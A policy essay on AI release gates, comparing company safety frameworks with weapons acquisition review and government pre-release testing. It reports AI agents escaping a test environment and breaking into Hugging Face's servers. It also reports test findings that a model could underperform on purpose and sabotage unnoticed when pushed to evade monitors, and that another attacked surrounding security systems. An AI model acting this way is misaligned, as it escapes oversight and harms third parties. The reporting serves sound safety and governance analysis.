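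OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first find that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. An airline regulator would not accept a weaker wing just because a competitor's was even weaker, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. A good wing protects its passengers whatever other airlines do, whereas one developer's restraint may do little if an equally dangerous model is already available.

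### A release that was late and restricted

OpenAI's model Astra is the clearest recent case of a threshold affecting a release. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI still stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026) and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

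On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good decision rule because uncertainty leads to a pause instead of a discussion. The monitoring also takes a lot of extra computing, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 per cent of the activity it monitors.

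On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. It reported that the company had delayed parts of development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI released the model broadly on 3 September but limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate work, which means the company accepted some commercial cost.

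It is less clear that the gate worked as written. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work. Meanwhile, it paused some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It therefore worked out what the safeguards had to achieve while the model was waiting for release, and then judged the model's safeguards sufficient.

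The published results are encouraging but include no passing scores. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. About 1 in 12 attempts got past Astra's own refusals, although further safeguards might catch some of those. In another test, OpenAI tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

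OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI points out that the testers had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall. It also promises to keep investigating. A panel could reasonably approve a release on that basis, but it should set a date by which the developer must either restore the monitoring or replace it.

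Outside testing would help most with judgements like these, if the testers get the version that people will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testing had confirmed this. It may well have been right, but the institute could not verify the fix before the release.

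### What American weapons programmes show

Defence has the longest record of using gates. Under American law, a major weapons programme can't enter full development until the official in charge of the decision has received a separate assessment of the programme's preliminary design review and certified that the weapon is highly likely to do its job. According to DAU, the programme must write down its review criteria well in advance, and an engineer from the Pentagon's central office assesses the largest programmes. DAU also lists a technical risk assessment independent of the programme and its chain of command. These arrangements meet most of the conditions for a sound decision, although the programme manager funds and staffs the review, and the Pentagon can waive it for national security reasons.

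Programmes have passed gates without the knowledge the gates were supposed to require. For more than twenty years, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has checked whether programmes have mature technologies at the start of development, a stable design at the critical design review, and controlled manufacturing at the start of production. As a sign of a stable design, it expects engineers to have released at least 90 per cent of the drawings by the critical design review. GAO has repeatedly found programmes that held the review with far fewer drawings released and then continued.

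In its 2006 assessment of 52 weapon systems, GAO found that development costs rose by an average of 4.8 per cent in programmes that began development with mature technologies and by 34.9 per cent in the others. The F-35 fighter is an example of going ahead too early. The Pentagon ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, when only one test aircraft had flown, and later had to pay for changes to aircraft it had already bought. The Pentagon's acting head of procurement called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice" in 2012.

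A weapons programme that has reached a late gate has contractors, jobs and supporters in Congress, so stopping it is harder for the decision-maker than approving it with a plan to catch up. Machine-learning projects rarely have factories in dozens of states, but the expense of a large training run and investors' interest in the release date may also make them hard to stop.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for machine-learning projects. Studies of medical recalls compare devices with and without clinical tests, not projects that met or missed their exit criteria. The nearest equivalent from a model developer is Anthropic's 2024 review of the first year of its own policy. Anthropic found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, and that tests in one area had not been designed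 to provide the required safety margin. The company judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but it wrote the rules and also decided whether breaking them mattered.

### What these comparisons cannot show

GAO's figures don't prove that waiting for mature technology would have saved the money. Programmes with immature technologies are often more ambitious, and an ambitious aircraft might run over budget even if its managers waited. As in the recall studies, good management could also explain the difference. GAO measured cost, so its figures are little help in estimating how many unsafe systems a gate stops.

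Outsiders also see only the systems that a gate approves. Suppose 100 systems reach a gate, and 20 of them are unsafe. The panel stops 15 of the unsafe ones and, by mistake, 10 of the safe ones. Of the 75 systems left, 5 (6.7 per cent) are unsafe, compared with 20 per cent if there had been no gate. But the public sees only the 5 failures and concludes that the gate doesn't work. Conversely, a panel that approves everything could have the same 6.7 per cent rate if better teams chose to work with it, and it would get credit that belongs to the teams.

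An organisation could learn more by testing its panels on files from finished projects. It could plant a known fault in some files, such as test images that also appear in the training data, and count how many panels find it. It could also add an outside reviewer to a randomly chosen half of its panels and compare the results. These experiments would cost little compared with the reviews themselves, but they would not show how panels behave under a real deadline, because rejecting a practice file does not put a contract at risk.

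### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a company's reviewers are independent. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

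The researchers had written to OpenAI's safety oversight groups to describe the dismissals and their concerns. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no more details. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

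Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have good reasons to protect security details, particularly after a break-in, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether the researchers broke a rule, how serious any violation was, or whether OpenAI would have treated someone in another department the same way, and Chan describes no independent finding.

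The three said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who sees a colleague lose their job after dealing with an outside evaluator may become more cautious, even if the colleague did something wrong that the company can't discuss. Fewer warnings will then reach the person who decides, who may take the silence to mean that nobody objects.

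Companies can reduce this problem by agreeing the rules beforehand. A written agreement with an outside evaluator could list what staff may share and name a contact whom reviewers could ask before sending a doubtful document. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy from retaliation, and sends reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member, but this is also a promise by an employer. NASA goes further by funding its technical authorities outside the project, and the aviation law of 2020 makes it illegal to interfere with authorised employees. A comparable rule for AI companies would let an outside body examine the dismissal of a safety reviewer and see the confidential evidence.

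### The government as an outside reviewer

Since June 2026, the US government has had a role in some release decisions. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

The government interventions that followed looked less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. These cases show that someone outside a company can stop or restrict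 a release, a check that none of the companies' own frameworks guarantees.

However, the arrangement lacks most of what makes such a decision sound. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose details of the framework. Without published thresholds, a developer can't know in advance what would count as a failure, and the public can't tell whether officials are more lenient with companies they favour. Officials have good reason to keep some test questions secret, but they could publish the thresholds, the name of the office that decides and the grounds for each restriction.

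Thirty days may also be too short. The government would receive a model before release, but the developer may still be changing its safeguards, as happened when the UK institute examined GPT-5.5. A useful rule would start the 30-day period when testers receive the final configuration and restart it after any substantial change.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

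The wait deals with harm done before release, which a release gate misses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a review before public release would have come too late. A model that helps to build its successor could also do harm before any customer has used it. A law that binds every American developer would partly solve the problem Anthropic cites for tying delays to competitors, although it would not bind developers abroad.

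David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry shapes to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The charge is plausible in one respect, since a large company like Amodei's can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small rival can. Limiting the law to developers of the most capable models would reduce this advantage, but it would not settle who chooses and pays the evaluators, or whether they can keep working in the industry after telling a company to stop.
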